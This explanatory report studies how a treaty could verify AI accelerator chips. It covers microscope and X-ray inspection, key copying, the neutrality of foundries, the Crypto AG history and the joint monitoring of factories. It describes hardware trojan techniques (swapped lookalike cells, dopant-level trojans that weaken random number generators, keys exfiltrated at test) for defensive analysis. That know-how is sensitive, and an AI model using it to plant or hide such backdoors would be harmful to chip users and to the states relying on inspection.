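The closest thing to a trial of this kind of inspection is an experiment in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023). The team had four real chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes, and the design files for each. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Thorben Moos, the team member who had designed them, secretly altered the files instead. For each chip, he made ten changes to the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, from which designers assemble a chip. Four of the changes made the file show an empty filler cell where the real chip had a working one, as though a factory had added something. The other six made the file show a different working cell from the one in the chip.

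His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing where they were. They milled away the package, etched off the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and had software compare about 3.4 million cells with the files. They found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 30 on the three older processes. On the 28-nanometer chip they found all four added cells but only three of the six replaced ones. The search also produced 517 false alarms, 360 of them on that chip. Some came from dirt, since a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells at this size, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). Puschner and colleagues expected a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips to improve the results.

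In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images to find out how much of the trouble came from the microscope. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. Averaging 50 examples of each type of cell removed most of the noise. They caught every change Moos had made, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

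They also found pairs of cells that look the same but do different things. The 28-nanometer chip had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometer chips had one each, and the 65-nanometer chip had none. Usually one cell in the pair does the logical opposite of the other, like a buffer, which passes its input along, and an inverter, which flips it. Dorschel and colleagues took the layout of a small open-source processor core and swapped two cells. The altered core gave all software the highest privileges, so any program could read keys that only the firmware should be able to read. They didn't manufacture the core, but its layout used the same kinds of cells that the others had photographed. A change this crude would be noticed as soon as a program did something it shouldn't be able to do. A trojan that waits for a secret command would need more swaps.

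A fairly easy remedy is to leave the lookalike cells out of sensitive designs. States could write this into an agreement, and the inspecting side could confirm it from the layout before production starts. But this addresses only swapped cells. Dorschel and colleagues exclude attackers who alter the manufacturing process itself, arguing that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an unrestricted attacker. A government that controls its foundry is close to being an unrestricted attacker.

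### Changes below the level of the wiring

A foundry can alter a circuit without moving any wires or cells. To make transistors, it adds traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Some dopants give the silicon spare electrons and others leave it short of them, and a transistor works only with the right kind in each place. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed that by exchanging the two kinds in parts of an inverter, a foundry could fix the inverter's output at 1 without changing the metal, the gates or the outlines of the transistors.

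They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator keeps two 128-bit random values, *K* and *c*, and encrypts *c* with *K* to produce its output. The trojan fixes all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* at constants the attacker knows, so the output depends on only *n* random bits. With *n* = 32, the output still passes the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency, and the generator passes its power-on self-test. The attacker has about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which would take 72 minutes at the million guesses a second assumed earlier for keys with 40 random bits.

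An identity key from such a generator would be almost worthless, even though the chip had apparently generated the key itself and no one had copied it. Becker and colleagues thought the change would be extremely hard to see by imaging. They also said no one had yet found a hardware trojan outside academic work, which could mean nobody had made one or detection methods were poor.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, found that the dopant change can be seen with an electron microscope after all. They polished a test chip down to the contacts that touch the transistors, then scanned it with the microscope's beam, which knocks electrons out of the surface. Regions that can easily draw in replacement electrons stay bright and the others go dark, depending partly on the kind of dopant. The inspector has to photograph one more layer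 than usual. Telling apart all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon takes four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. The researchers estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification, so it could need more than 1,200 at the higher one.

This was on a chip made with a 180-nanometer process from the late 1990s. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that finding dopant trojans is possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large designs on modern processes. Dorschel and colleagues likewise expect imaging the dopants across a whole chip to be costly. Still, the later result shows that these trojans can be detected in principle, which matters if inspectors only have to examine a small part of the chip.

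### From one square millimeter to a whole accelerator

Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometer chip is several generations behind the 7-nanometer class of recent Ascend processors, and further behind the 4-nanometer class of the H100 and Blackwell. It also has flat transistors, while the transistors in these accelerators stand up from the surface as fins.

Size is an even bigger problem than age. The team needed about 36 hours of microscope time to image 0.96 square millimeters. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimeters, so at the same speed one microscope would need about three and a half years to image one layer of one chip. If false alarms occurred at the same rate per square millimeter, someone would have to check about 300,000 of them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and its smaller features would need higher magnification, although the thicker wires in the upper layers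 would need less magnification.

X-rays can see inside a chip without removing its layers. In 2024, a group led from a Swiss laboratory imaged a commercial 7-nanometer chip in three dimensions at a record resolution of 4 nanometers (Paul Scherrer Institute, *New X-ray world record*), which is sharp enough to show the transistors in current AI chips. But the sample was a sliver less than 5 micrometers across, cut from the chip with a beam of ions, and the X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour. An H100 processor would make about 41 million such slivers, so imaging all of them would take about 4,700 years even at an hour each.

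The same institute had earlier imaged a 16-nanometer-class chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers with a related method that can zoom in on a chosen region and doesn't require cutting out a sample. Ordinary laboratories would get much less detail from commercial X-ray machines, which typically resolve 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That resolution would show the larger wiring but not the transistors, though such a machine might still help find an extra component in the package.

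Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to make electron microscopy faster, all of which cost more. A laboratory could work on many sampled chips at once. It could divide each layer among many electron beams (some machines that write masks already have 260,000 beams). It could also use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, strip each copy to a different depth, and photograph all the layers at the same time.

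Using separate copies has a drawback if the foundry altered only some of the chips. If inspectors sample 100 chips and photograph a different one of 100 layers in each, only one chip in the sample can reveal a trojan that shows up in a single layer. With 1,000 altered chips among 100,000, the chance of catching the trojan is 1%, compared with 63% if inspectors photographed every layer of all 100 chips. They would need to sample 100 times as many chips to bring the chance back to 63%. Separate copies work well for finding a trojan in every chip, but buying more microscopes would be better for finding one in a minority of chips.

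### Looking only at the security block

Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only the part of the chip that matters, such as the security module. This would save far more time than any of the faster methods. If the root of trust took up one square millimeter, one microscope working at Puschner and colleagues' speed could photograph a layer in about 37 hours and 100 layers in about five months. A hundred microscopes could do this for a hundred chips in the same five months. Finer features would make it slower and better microscopes would make it faster, but a state could carry out a project of this size. Checking the dopants in such a small area also becomes conceivable.

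It would also help with secrecy. Neither NVIDIA nor Huawei would want to give a rival's government the layout of its best accelerator, but the root of trust contains little that makes an accelerator fast. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose putting security functions in a dedicated block whose design outsiders can audit, but an attacker can disconnect a separate block more easily than one whose parts are spread throughout the chip. They guess that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced AI work.

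The inspectors would still have to look a little beyond the block. Baker and colleagues point out that a root of trust could be a decoy, perfectly made but not connected to the rest of the chip in the way the design shows. It would then sign whatever the inspectors wanted while the accelerator ran something else. So the inspectors would have to trace the wires leading out of the block, and perhaps photograph the memory that holds the first firmware the chip runs. Examining the block also wouldn't show how fast the accelerator is. To check whether the state had understated its chips' performance, the inspectors would have to look at the computing circuits or test some chips themselves.

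### When the design itself is dishonest

The microscope experiments start from the assumption that the design is free of trojans and somebody changed the chip afterward. Puschner and colleagues state this explicitly, as do Dorschel and colleagues. That assumption suits a company that sends its own layout to a foundry it doesn't trust. But when the inspected state's own company supplies the layout, the trojan can already be in the file the inspectors use as their reference, and the chips will match that file.

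Finding a backdoor in a disclosed design is more like reviewing software than microscopy, and publishing the design doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find one. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers. The standard includes two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and whoever chose them could have known a hidden relation between them that makes the output predictable. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency knew it, but reading the standard can't confirm this.

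Aarne and Petrie propose that the states review the design together and require a justification for each choice, so that an arbitrary-looking number or circuit would stand out. They think sufficiently suspicious states might insist on jointly developing a new design. Either approach is more realistic for a small root of trust than for an accelerator with 80 billion transistors. Disclosing the design would also help the inspecting side even if it didn't fully trust the review, because the inspected state couldn't easily explain away a chip that differed from the layout it had handed over.

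### What no microscope can find

Suppose the states agree on a clean root of trust without lookalike cells, and the inspectors photograph that block in 1,000 random chips and find every transistor in place. They could then be reasonably sure that few of the 100,000 chips have an altered root of trust. But they still wouldn't know whether the factory kept copies of the private keys, because copying a key doesn't alter the chip. With *n* = 0, the formula gives a detection chance of zero for any sample size. Even if the inspectors could read the key from a sampled chip's fuses, they would only confirm that it was the right key.

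Imaging can confirm that the chip contains the agreed random number generator and that the circuit has no permanent way to send the key out. But test equipment could still have read the key before the factory locked the fuses, and to rule that out, the states would need a different way of creating keys.

False certificates also leave no marks on the genuine accelerators. Inspectors who opened devices from the racks would find cheap substitutes, but they wouldn't catch a state that left the genuine accelerators in place and used copied keys elsewhere to sign false statements about the accelerators' work.

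A state with its own foundry can also make more accelerators than it declares and never enroll the extra ones. Inspectors sample only from the declared chips, so they would never select any of the extras.

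## Would a foundry in a third country be trusted by both sides?

If a foundry in another country makes the accelerators, the inspected state can't simply order it to run extra wafers or alter a mask. It would have to persuade or infiltrate a foreign company. In 2024 TSMC made chips for more than 500 companies, many of which compete with each other and trust TSMC to keep their most valuable layouts secret. TSMC would risk losing that business if it were caught forging chips for a government.

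The foundry could also tell inspectors how many wafers it started and how many chips it delivered, so they wouldn't depend on the inspected state's scrap counts. It could give them a copy of the layout it received, which they could compare with the one the inspected state disclosed. If the foundry and the test house are in different countries, OpenTitan's assumption that they don't collude becomes reasonable again.

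Even if the foundry is honest, the designer supplies the layout, may have put a backdoor in it, and may also run the certificate authority. If the designer generates the identity keys and a contractor loads them at final test, the foundry never handles them. Fear for its reputation also deters a company only from misconduct that might be discovered, and copying a key leaves no mark on the chip.

### How neutral are Taiwan and South Korea?

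TSMC and Samsung are the only companies outside the United States and China that make leading accelerator chips in volume for other firms, and both depend on the United States. South Korea, where Samsung is based, is a US treaty ally and hosts about 28,500 American troops. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, has no such treaty but buys most of its weapons from the United States. Both companies need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and American machines for many other manufacturing steps.

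The US government has legal power over what TSMC's plants in Taiwan make. The plants fall under US export controls because their equipment contains American technology, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips to China. By the following spring, the company faced a possible fine of over $1 billion, President Trump was considering tariffs on chips, and TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States. TSMC would have much better reasons to refuse a secret request to copy keys than to refuse an export order, but a Chinese inspector could still reasonably doubt that it would refuse much that the US government asked.

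Samsung is more exposed to China, because it makes a large share of its flash memory in the Chinese city of Xi'an. It also needs American permission to send equipment there, and in 2025 the US government replaced a standing permission with one that Samsung has to renew each year. Either government could do Samsung serious harm if it caught the company helping the other. That threat may be a better reason to trust Samsung than neutrality would be, but either government could also use it to demand a favor.

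Taiwan also poses a problem because Beijing considers it part of China and wouldn't sign an agreement that called it a third country. Diplomats have found ways around this before. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear material even though Taiwan isn't a member. A blockade or a war would be harder to get around, since it would stop production when the two sides trusted each other least.

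Other countries have chip factories too, but most are well behind:

| Host | Most advanced process in 2026 | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2 nm | TSMC |
| South Korea | 2 nm | Samsung |
| Japan | 2 nm in trial production, with volume planned for 2027 | Rapidus, with Japanese government funding |
| Ireland | 3–4 nm class | Intel |
| Israel | 7 nm class | Intel |
| Germany | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries, based in the US and mostly owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund |
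| Singapore | 22 nm | UMC, a Taiwanese company |

Ireland is the strongest candidate on paper because it belongs to no military alliance and has a plant that could make something close to an H100, but Intel owns the plant, and the US government has a stake in Intel. Germany and Singapore could make a small security chip, but not a competitive accelerator. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could win customers by appearing less tied to American policy. Those companies would still need a foundry like TSMC or Samsung to match the leading accelerators.

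The designer's nationality also matters. NVIDIA accelerators made in Taiwan still have an American layout and an American root key. US export controls, as CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out, bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at foreign plants such as TSMC's, so Huawei has to use factories in China.

The United States could lift that ban as part of an agreement, and China would get better chips than SMIC can make. But China would again depend on a supplier that Washington cut off in 2020. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. China would be unlikely to abandon that goal to make inspections easier.

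### The Swiss company that belonged to the CIA

Governments have relied on a supplier in a neutral country for sensitive hardware before. Crypto AG, based near the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries for use by their diplomats, soldiers and spies. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Daily Herald, draws on the two agencies' internal histories. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

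In the 1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the US National Security Agency, realized that an electronic machine could produce characters that looked random but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The NSA then designed the entire inner workings of a model that Crypto AG launched in 1967. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everybody else. The rigged machines had weak algorithms rather than crude back doors, and they didn't send out their keys. According to the BND, a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and had to look like an honest mistake if anyone found it. A rigged generator of identity keys would need the same two properties.

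Engineers who could see inside the machines noticed the weaknesses anyway. Peter Frutiger apparently repaired those in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, both hired in 1978, became convinced that they could break one model by comparing 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that it worried the NSA. Executives realized only after it had gone into 50 machines, which they sold to banks.

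The customers had much less evidence. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he did not know the machines were rigged. After he came home and began talking to the press, at least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts. Iran was not one of them, and it resumed buying almost immediately. This weakens the argument that a foundry will behave because it has a reputation to lose. Crypto AG had one too, and it stayed in business for more than two decades after the scandal, with American money in its later years.

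The Swiss government was less neutral than customers supposed. *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary body that oversees Swiss intelligence, describes how the company's head of research told the federal police in 1977 that it belonged to German and American intelligence organizations. From 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that this was true. It collected technical details so that it could read the messages too, later with American consent, and did not tell successive defense ministers. The delegation found that this cooperation was legal. Swiss law still lets a foreign service use a Swiss company to spy on other countries, provided Swiss intelligence takes part.

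It also recommended that Swiss authorities buy encryption only from suppliers that develop and produce their equipment in Switzerland, because only then can the authorities check the devices and influence the design. Crypto AG's foreign customers had relied on equipment from a supplier in another country.

A treaty could avoid some of what went wrong with Crypto AG. Its customers bought closed machines, whereas inspectors would have an agreed design and could open a sample of finished chips. TSMC's shares also trade publicly, so nobody could buy the whole company in secret. But an intelligence agency wouldn't need to own a foundry if it could recruit a few people with access to the masks or the test equipment. And the Soviet Union and China, the potential customers most like the parties to a treaty between rivals, never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West despite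 Swiss neutrality.

### An honest foundry can be fooled

A foundry may follow every rule it knows of and still make chips for the wrong customer. TechInsights found a TSMC processor inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, and it matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of that design, and that most had probably ended up with Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, also gives a figure of more than 2.9 million, while government officials told CSIS it was more than two million. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of the finished packages worked. On those figures, Huawei had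 enough dies for between 750,000 and 1.1 million working accelerators.

SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If its count of 2.9 million TSMC-made dies is right, those dies alone could have covered both years. The order was small for TSMC. Even if only 100 dies fit on a wafer, it would have taken about 29,000 wafers, or roughly 0.1% of what the company shipped in 2023 and 2024.

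The US government responded by investigating TSMC, which said it was cooperating. In January 2025, the government also put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei and issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Under this rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced chip it exports needs a license unless the foundry has carried out certain checks, according to a 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee published.

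The rule soon became hard to rely on, for reasons that had little to do with foundries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce a broader regulation on AI exports. The foundry rule was linked to that regulation, so companies could no longer be sure it applied. In June 2026, the Miami Herald reported that two senators had warned of another gap that might let subsidiaries of Chinese companies order custom chips. In August, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China was still asking the Commerce Department to confirm that the foundry rule was in force (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

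A state could evade a treaty in the same way, by using a front company to get chips that it never enrolled. The identity register could list 100,000 accelerators, all genuine, while the state ran 2.9 million dies somewhere else.

The foundry does have the advantage of seeing the chip's layout. Heim argued that TSMC could tell from the design that the chip was for AI, and should have refused to make it for a company based in China. Leading accelerators are unusually large and have distinctive connections to their memory, so they are hard to disguise as ordinary processors. A treaty could require foundries to report every such design, along with the customer and the number of wafers. That seems feasible because there are so few advanced foundries, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers partly for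 this reason. These reports wouldn't show where the chips went after delivery, but they would give the inspecting side a wafer count to compare with the declarations.

### What the inspected state has to fear

The inspected state also has to worry about being cheated. Its accelerators would come from a foreign factory, perhaps with keys or firmware that a rival could influence, and would go into some of its most sensitive data centers. It might suspect that the chips could report their location, shut down on command or leak data.

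China raised these suspicions in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited American experts' claims that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location before they could be exported. NVIDIA denied that the H20 had any backdoor. In August, its chief security officer argued in a longer published reply that no chip should have kill switches or backdoors because they would help hackers.

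Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China. When the Trump administration agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200, it required testing in the United States before export, among other conditions, so chips made in Taiwan would pass through a rival's territory on their way to China. Beijing reportedly held up the first imports and later approved some. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of its resistance came from fear of spying and how much from industrial policy. Either motive would make it harder to agree on a foreign root of trust.

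The technical basis for the fear is mixed. An identity key only signs messages, so it can't track or disable anything by itself. To verify its location, a chip signs replies to servers in known places, which measure how long the replies take. NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software that works in roughly this way. The inspected state could block such tracking by keeping its accelerators off outside networks and letting inspectors run their checks on site. Disabling a chip would take a hidden circuit or malicious firmware, so the key that approves firmware updates is more dangerous to the inspected state than the identity key. An agreement could require both states to approve each update, but neither joint approval nor network isolation would protect against a circuit that the designer or foundry had hidden in the silicon.

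China has responded to a foreign root of trust before, by making its own. In the 2000s, computer makers began installing the TPM, the standard security chip mentioned earlier, which came from an industry group led by American companies. China restricted its import and in 2007 published a specification for an alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module. The module did much the same job but used Chinese encryption methods and came from Chinese manufacturers. The next major version of the TPM standard, in 2014, let manufacturers choose among encryption methods, including the Chinese ones, and Chinese firms began making chips that followed it.

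So China and the West eventually agreed on how such a chip should communicate, but not on who should make it. The same compromise could work for the messages accelerators send to inspectors. But it would give the keys back to the inspected state's own suppliers, which the inspecting side wanted to avoid.

### What the Pentagon learned about trusted suppliers

The United States has tried for two decades to make sure it can trust the factories that make its military chips. Under the Trusted Foundry program, an office of the Defense Department accredits companies that design, make, package or test them. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from a defense industry association, lists what accreditation should ensure. The supplier has to track who has each chip at every step, prevent tampering and attempts to copy or study the design, and face no reasonable threats to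 its supply. A company generally also needs a government security clearance for the site, which involves a review of its foreign ownership, and has to repeat the process from time to time.

The program began with one advanced supplier, IBM. In 2004 the government signed a ten-year contract, reportedly worth about $600 million, for access to IBM's American chip plants. IBM's chip business was losing money, and in 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, which was owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take the business over. US officials approved the sale and the Pentagon arranged to keep using the plants, but after spending ten years building up trust in them, the Pentagon had no say in whether IBM kept them.

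Trusted chips also fell behind commercial ones. GlobalFoundries, the Pentagon's main trusted supplier, stopped developing a 7-nanometer process in 2018, which left it at least a generation behind TSMC. Military orders are too small to pay for a leading factory, and the companies that own such factories have little reason to reorganize them around security clearances.

By 2020, Pentagon officials were promoting a different approach, which they called zero trust. The buyer assumes that an adversary may already be somewhere in the supply chain and collects evidence about the chips at each stage, instead of relying on a secure site. In principle, this would let the military buy from the most advanced commercial factories. It also accounts for dishonest employees, whom perimeter security at an accredited plant does not stop.

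NDIA was cautious about the change, calling zero trust for hardware an unproven concept with unknown costs. It pointed out that nobody can patch a compromised chip the way they can patch software, and thought that buying from an accredited source would always be the best protection. Two of the paper's authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had an obvious interest in accreditation. NDIA proposed combining the two approaches, so that accreditation would count as one piece of evidence about a chip's risk.

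In 2023 the Pentagon awarded GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion for chips from its accredited plants. In 2024 the US government granted Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the military in a protected part of its factories.

The program's methods would be hard to adapt to a foundry that both sides have to trust. An American clearance means the American government has investigated a company's owners and staff and considers them loyal, which wouldn't reassure a Chinese inspector. Each government would want its own people to watch the work.

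## What would joint observation of a factory involve, and what would it miss?

Under joint observation, both sides keep people and instruments, for as long as production lasts, at the sites where companies make, test and enroll accelerators. No chip factory is publicly known to have worked this way. But rivals have watched each other's missile plants, and international inspectors have spent years inside a plant that separates plutonium.

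### A factory locked to one design

Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed list of measures. They wrote it mainly for what they call a guarantee processor, a security chip that would sit next to an accelerator and check what it computes. An international body, the member states or both would oversee production.

The factory's machines would make only the agreed design, and a representative of the international body would have to authorize each machine before it could make anything else. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip at a randomly chosen site. Cameras would run at every site, and each major bloc would have, for example, one person there at all times. Employees would go through background checks for ties to intelligence agencies. Chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging. Each customer would get a random assortment of chips, so a state that had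 corrupted one batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the procedures, paying people who find flaws in them, and inviting outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to get compromised chips through. They see little point in secrecy because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

They think an attacker would find it extremely difficult to get even a few altered chips past all this. If a state controlled one of five test sites, the chance that ten altered chips would all go there is about one in ten million, which supports their view. But the honest sites would also have to recognize an altered chip, and electrical tests usually miss small trojans.

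Randomness does much less against copied keys, because a corrupt test site can copy the key of any chip that arrives. If the site handles a fifth of 100,000 chips, it can copy 20,000 keys. If the inspected state then buys half of all the chips, it will own about 10,000 of the chips whose keys were copied. Random assignment to customers achieves nothing if the factory supplies only the inspected state. The list has no separate measure for how the chip gets its identity key, the step that matters most here.

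### From a security chip to an accelerator

The production of a guarantee processor would be fairly easy to observe. Petrie and Aarne note that the processor can be smaller, simpler and slower than an accelerator. An older factory could therefore be dedicated to making it.

Accelerators need a leading foundry, which also makes phone chips and much else on the same machines. Locking those machines to one design would shut down the rest of the foundry's business. Instead, its lithography machines would have to reject any mask that wasn't on an approved list. Observers would also have to cover the memory, the interposer and the board. Petrie and Aarne point out that putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own silicon would prevent anyone from diverting accelerators before the processor was added, but observers would then have to monitor the processor's production at the leading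 foundry too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have a technical body coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or might make AI chips. Under Article VI, this monitoring would run from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly. The body would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data center. Any plant the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. The treaty's executive council could also cap annual production to prevent states from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing from the treaty.

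MIRI considers monitoring feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. It estimates in its notes that only two or three plants support the TSMC process used for most AI chips, that two or three companies dominate memory production, and that one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If monitoring proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips, which would still need some monitoring.

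The article is mostly about where chips go, and it leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Aarne and Petrie's list could fill part of that gap, but it would take more people than it suggests. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. Staffing a single post at one plant for each of MIRI's five production steps would take about 25 people from each bloc, and one person can't see much of a leading foundry.

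### One box of wafers

Wafers travel around a foundry in sealed boxes of 25. Each wafer holds 60 processors the size of an H100, so one box holds 1,500. Suppose 1,050 of them work, and observers from both sides follow the box from start to finish.

The observers begin at the mask shop. They have a hash of the agreed layout file, and any edit to the file would change the hash, so they can confirm that the shop loaded the right one. They can count the masks, seal each in its case and log every time it leaves storage. This would make it hard to swap in a second version of a mask for a few wafers.

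The pattern on the mask is harder to check. Light blurs the pattern at this scale, so the foundry's software distorts the shapes in the layout to make them print correctly. The mask therefore never quite matches the layout, and inspectors would need the foundry's model of its own process, one of its most valuable secrets, to tell a correction from a malicious change.

The wafers then spend about three months going through a thousand or more steps. Each wafer carries a number, so the observers can check that 25 go in and the same 25 come out. They can compare the number of wafers with the foundry's purchases of blank ones. They can also count exposures. An H100 fills nearly the whole area that a lithography machine prints at once, so each mask should make roughly 60 exposures per wafer, and a much higher total would suggest extra wafers. (Foundries sometimes wash off a badly printed layer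 and print it again, which would give a dishonest one an excuse for a small excess.)

An observer in the clean room mostly sees closed boxes moving along rails and machines with their doors shut. The recipe for each step (its temperatures, gases, doses and times) is on a screen that the foundry won't want the observer to read. Changing a recipe is a clumsy way to attack a chip because it affects the whole wafer, but it could weaken a circuit that the designer made unusually sensitive, such as the noise source in a random number generator. The exposure counts come from the machines' software, which observers would have to trust unless they installed their own counters.

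At wafer test, 450 of the processors fail. An unobserved producer could report some working chips as scrap, but observers can prevent this without knowing which chips work. MIRI's draft treats broken and defective AI chips as functional until the technical body certifies their destruction, and Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility. The observers then have to account for all 1,500 chips, 1,050 good and 450 rejected.

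The observers would learn much less about the test itself. A tester finds broken circuits by setting and reading values inside the chip, and the same access may let it read a secret. The private keys of 1,050 chips take up 34 kilobytes, which a test house could easily hide in the much larger file of results that it sends to the designer. An observer standing next to the tester wouldn't notice. The observers could disconnect the test computers from outside networks and keep the disks, but they would also have to know that the test program running was the one they had reviewed.

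Enrollment is easier to check. Each side could attach its own recorder to the socket that holds the chip and log each chip's public key and identifier as they come out. By the end of the day there should be 1,050 accelerators and 1,050 entries. If there were 1,060 entries, the observers could look for the ten false certificates while all the chips were still in the room.

### A register for each side

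The two sides could keep separate lists. Petrie and Aarne note in a footnote that the manufacturer normally supplies the table accelerators could use to look up each other's public keys. For a multilateral scheme, they suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that third parties can check them all for consistency.

The same method would suit a treaty's identity register. Neither side would need to trust the other's computers or the chip maker's, and a country that trusted neither side would only need to believe the two weren't conspiring. If a party later added or removed entries, the others could tell because its list would no longer match theirs.

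A copied or predictable key would pass this comparison, since its public half is the same in every register. Separate registers are an inexpensive and effective defense against false entries, but they don't show whether the private keys are secret.

### Thirty inspectors outside a missile plant

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the first 24 Americans arrived in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk in July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors reached a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors on both sides could watch the gates day and night and patrol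 the fence, but they couldn't go inside.

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles were alike, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters. The Americans could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, opening eight at random would have had a 57% chance of finding one.

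CargoScan led to the most serious dispute. The Soviet Union feared that it would reveal secrets of the SS-25, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). On March 1, 1990, Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan a railcar leaving the plant, saying the two sides hadn't yet agreed on how to operate the machine. The railcar sat in a building at the gate, under American watch, until March 9, when the Soviets took it away unscanned. Two more followed the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month, the machine was running under revised procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

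Because the inspectors were there throughout, they could measure all three railcars by hand and look inside one canister while their governments argued. Some smaller questions, about procedures, site preparation and housing, took longer to settle and remained open for more than a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

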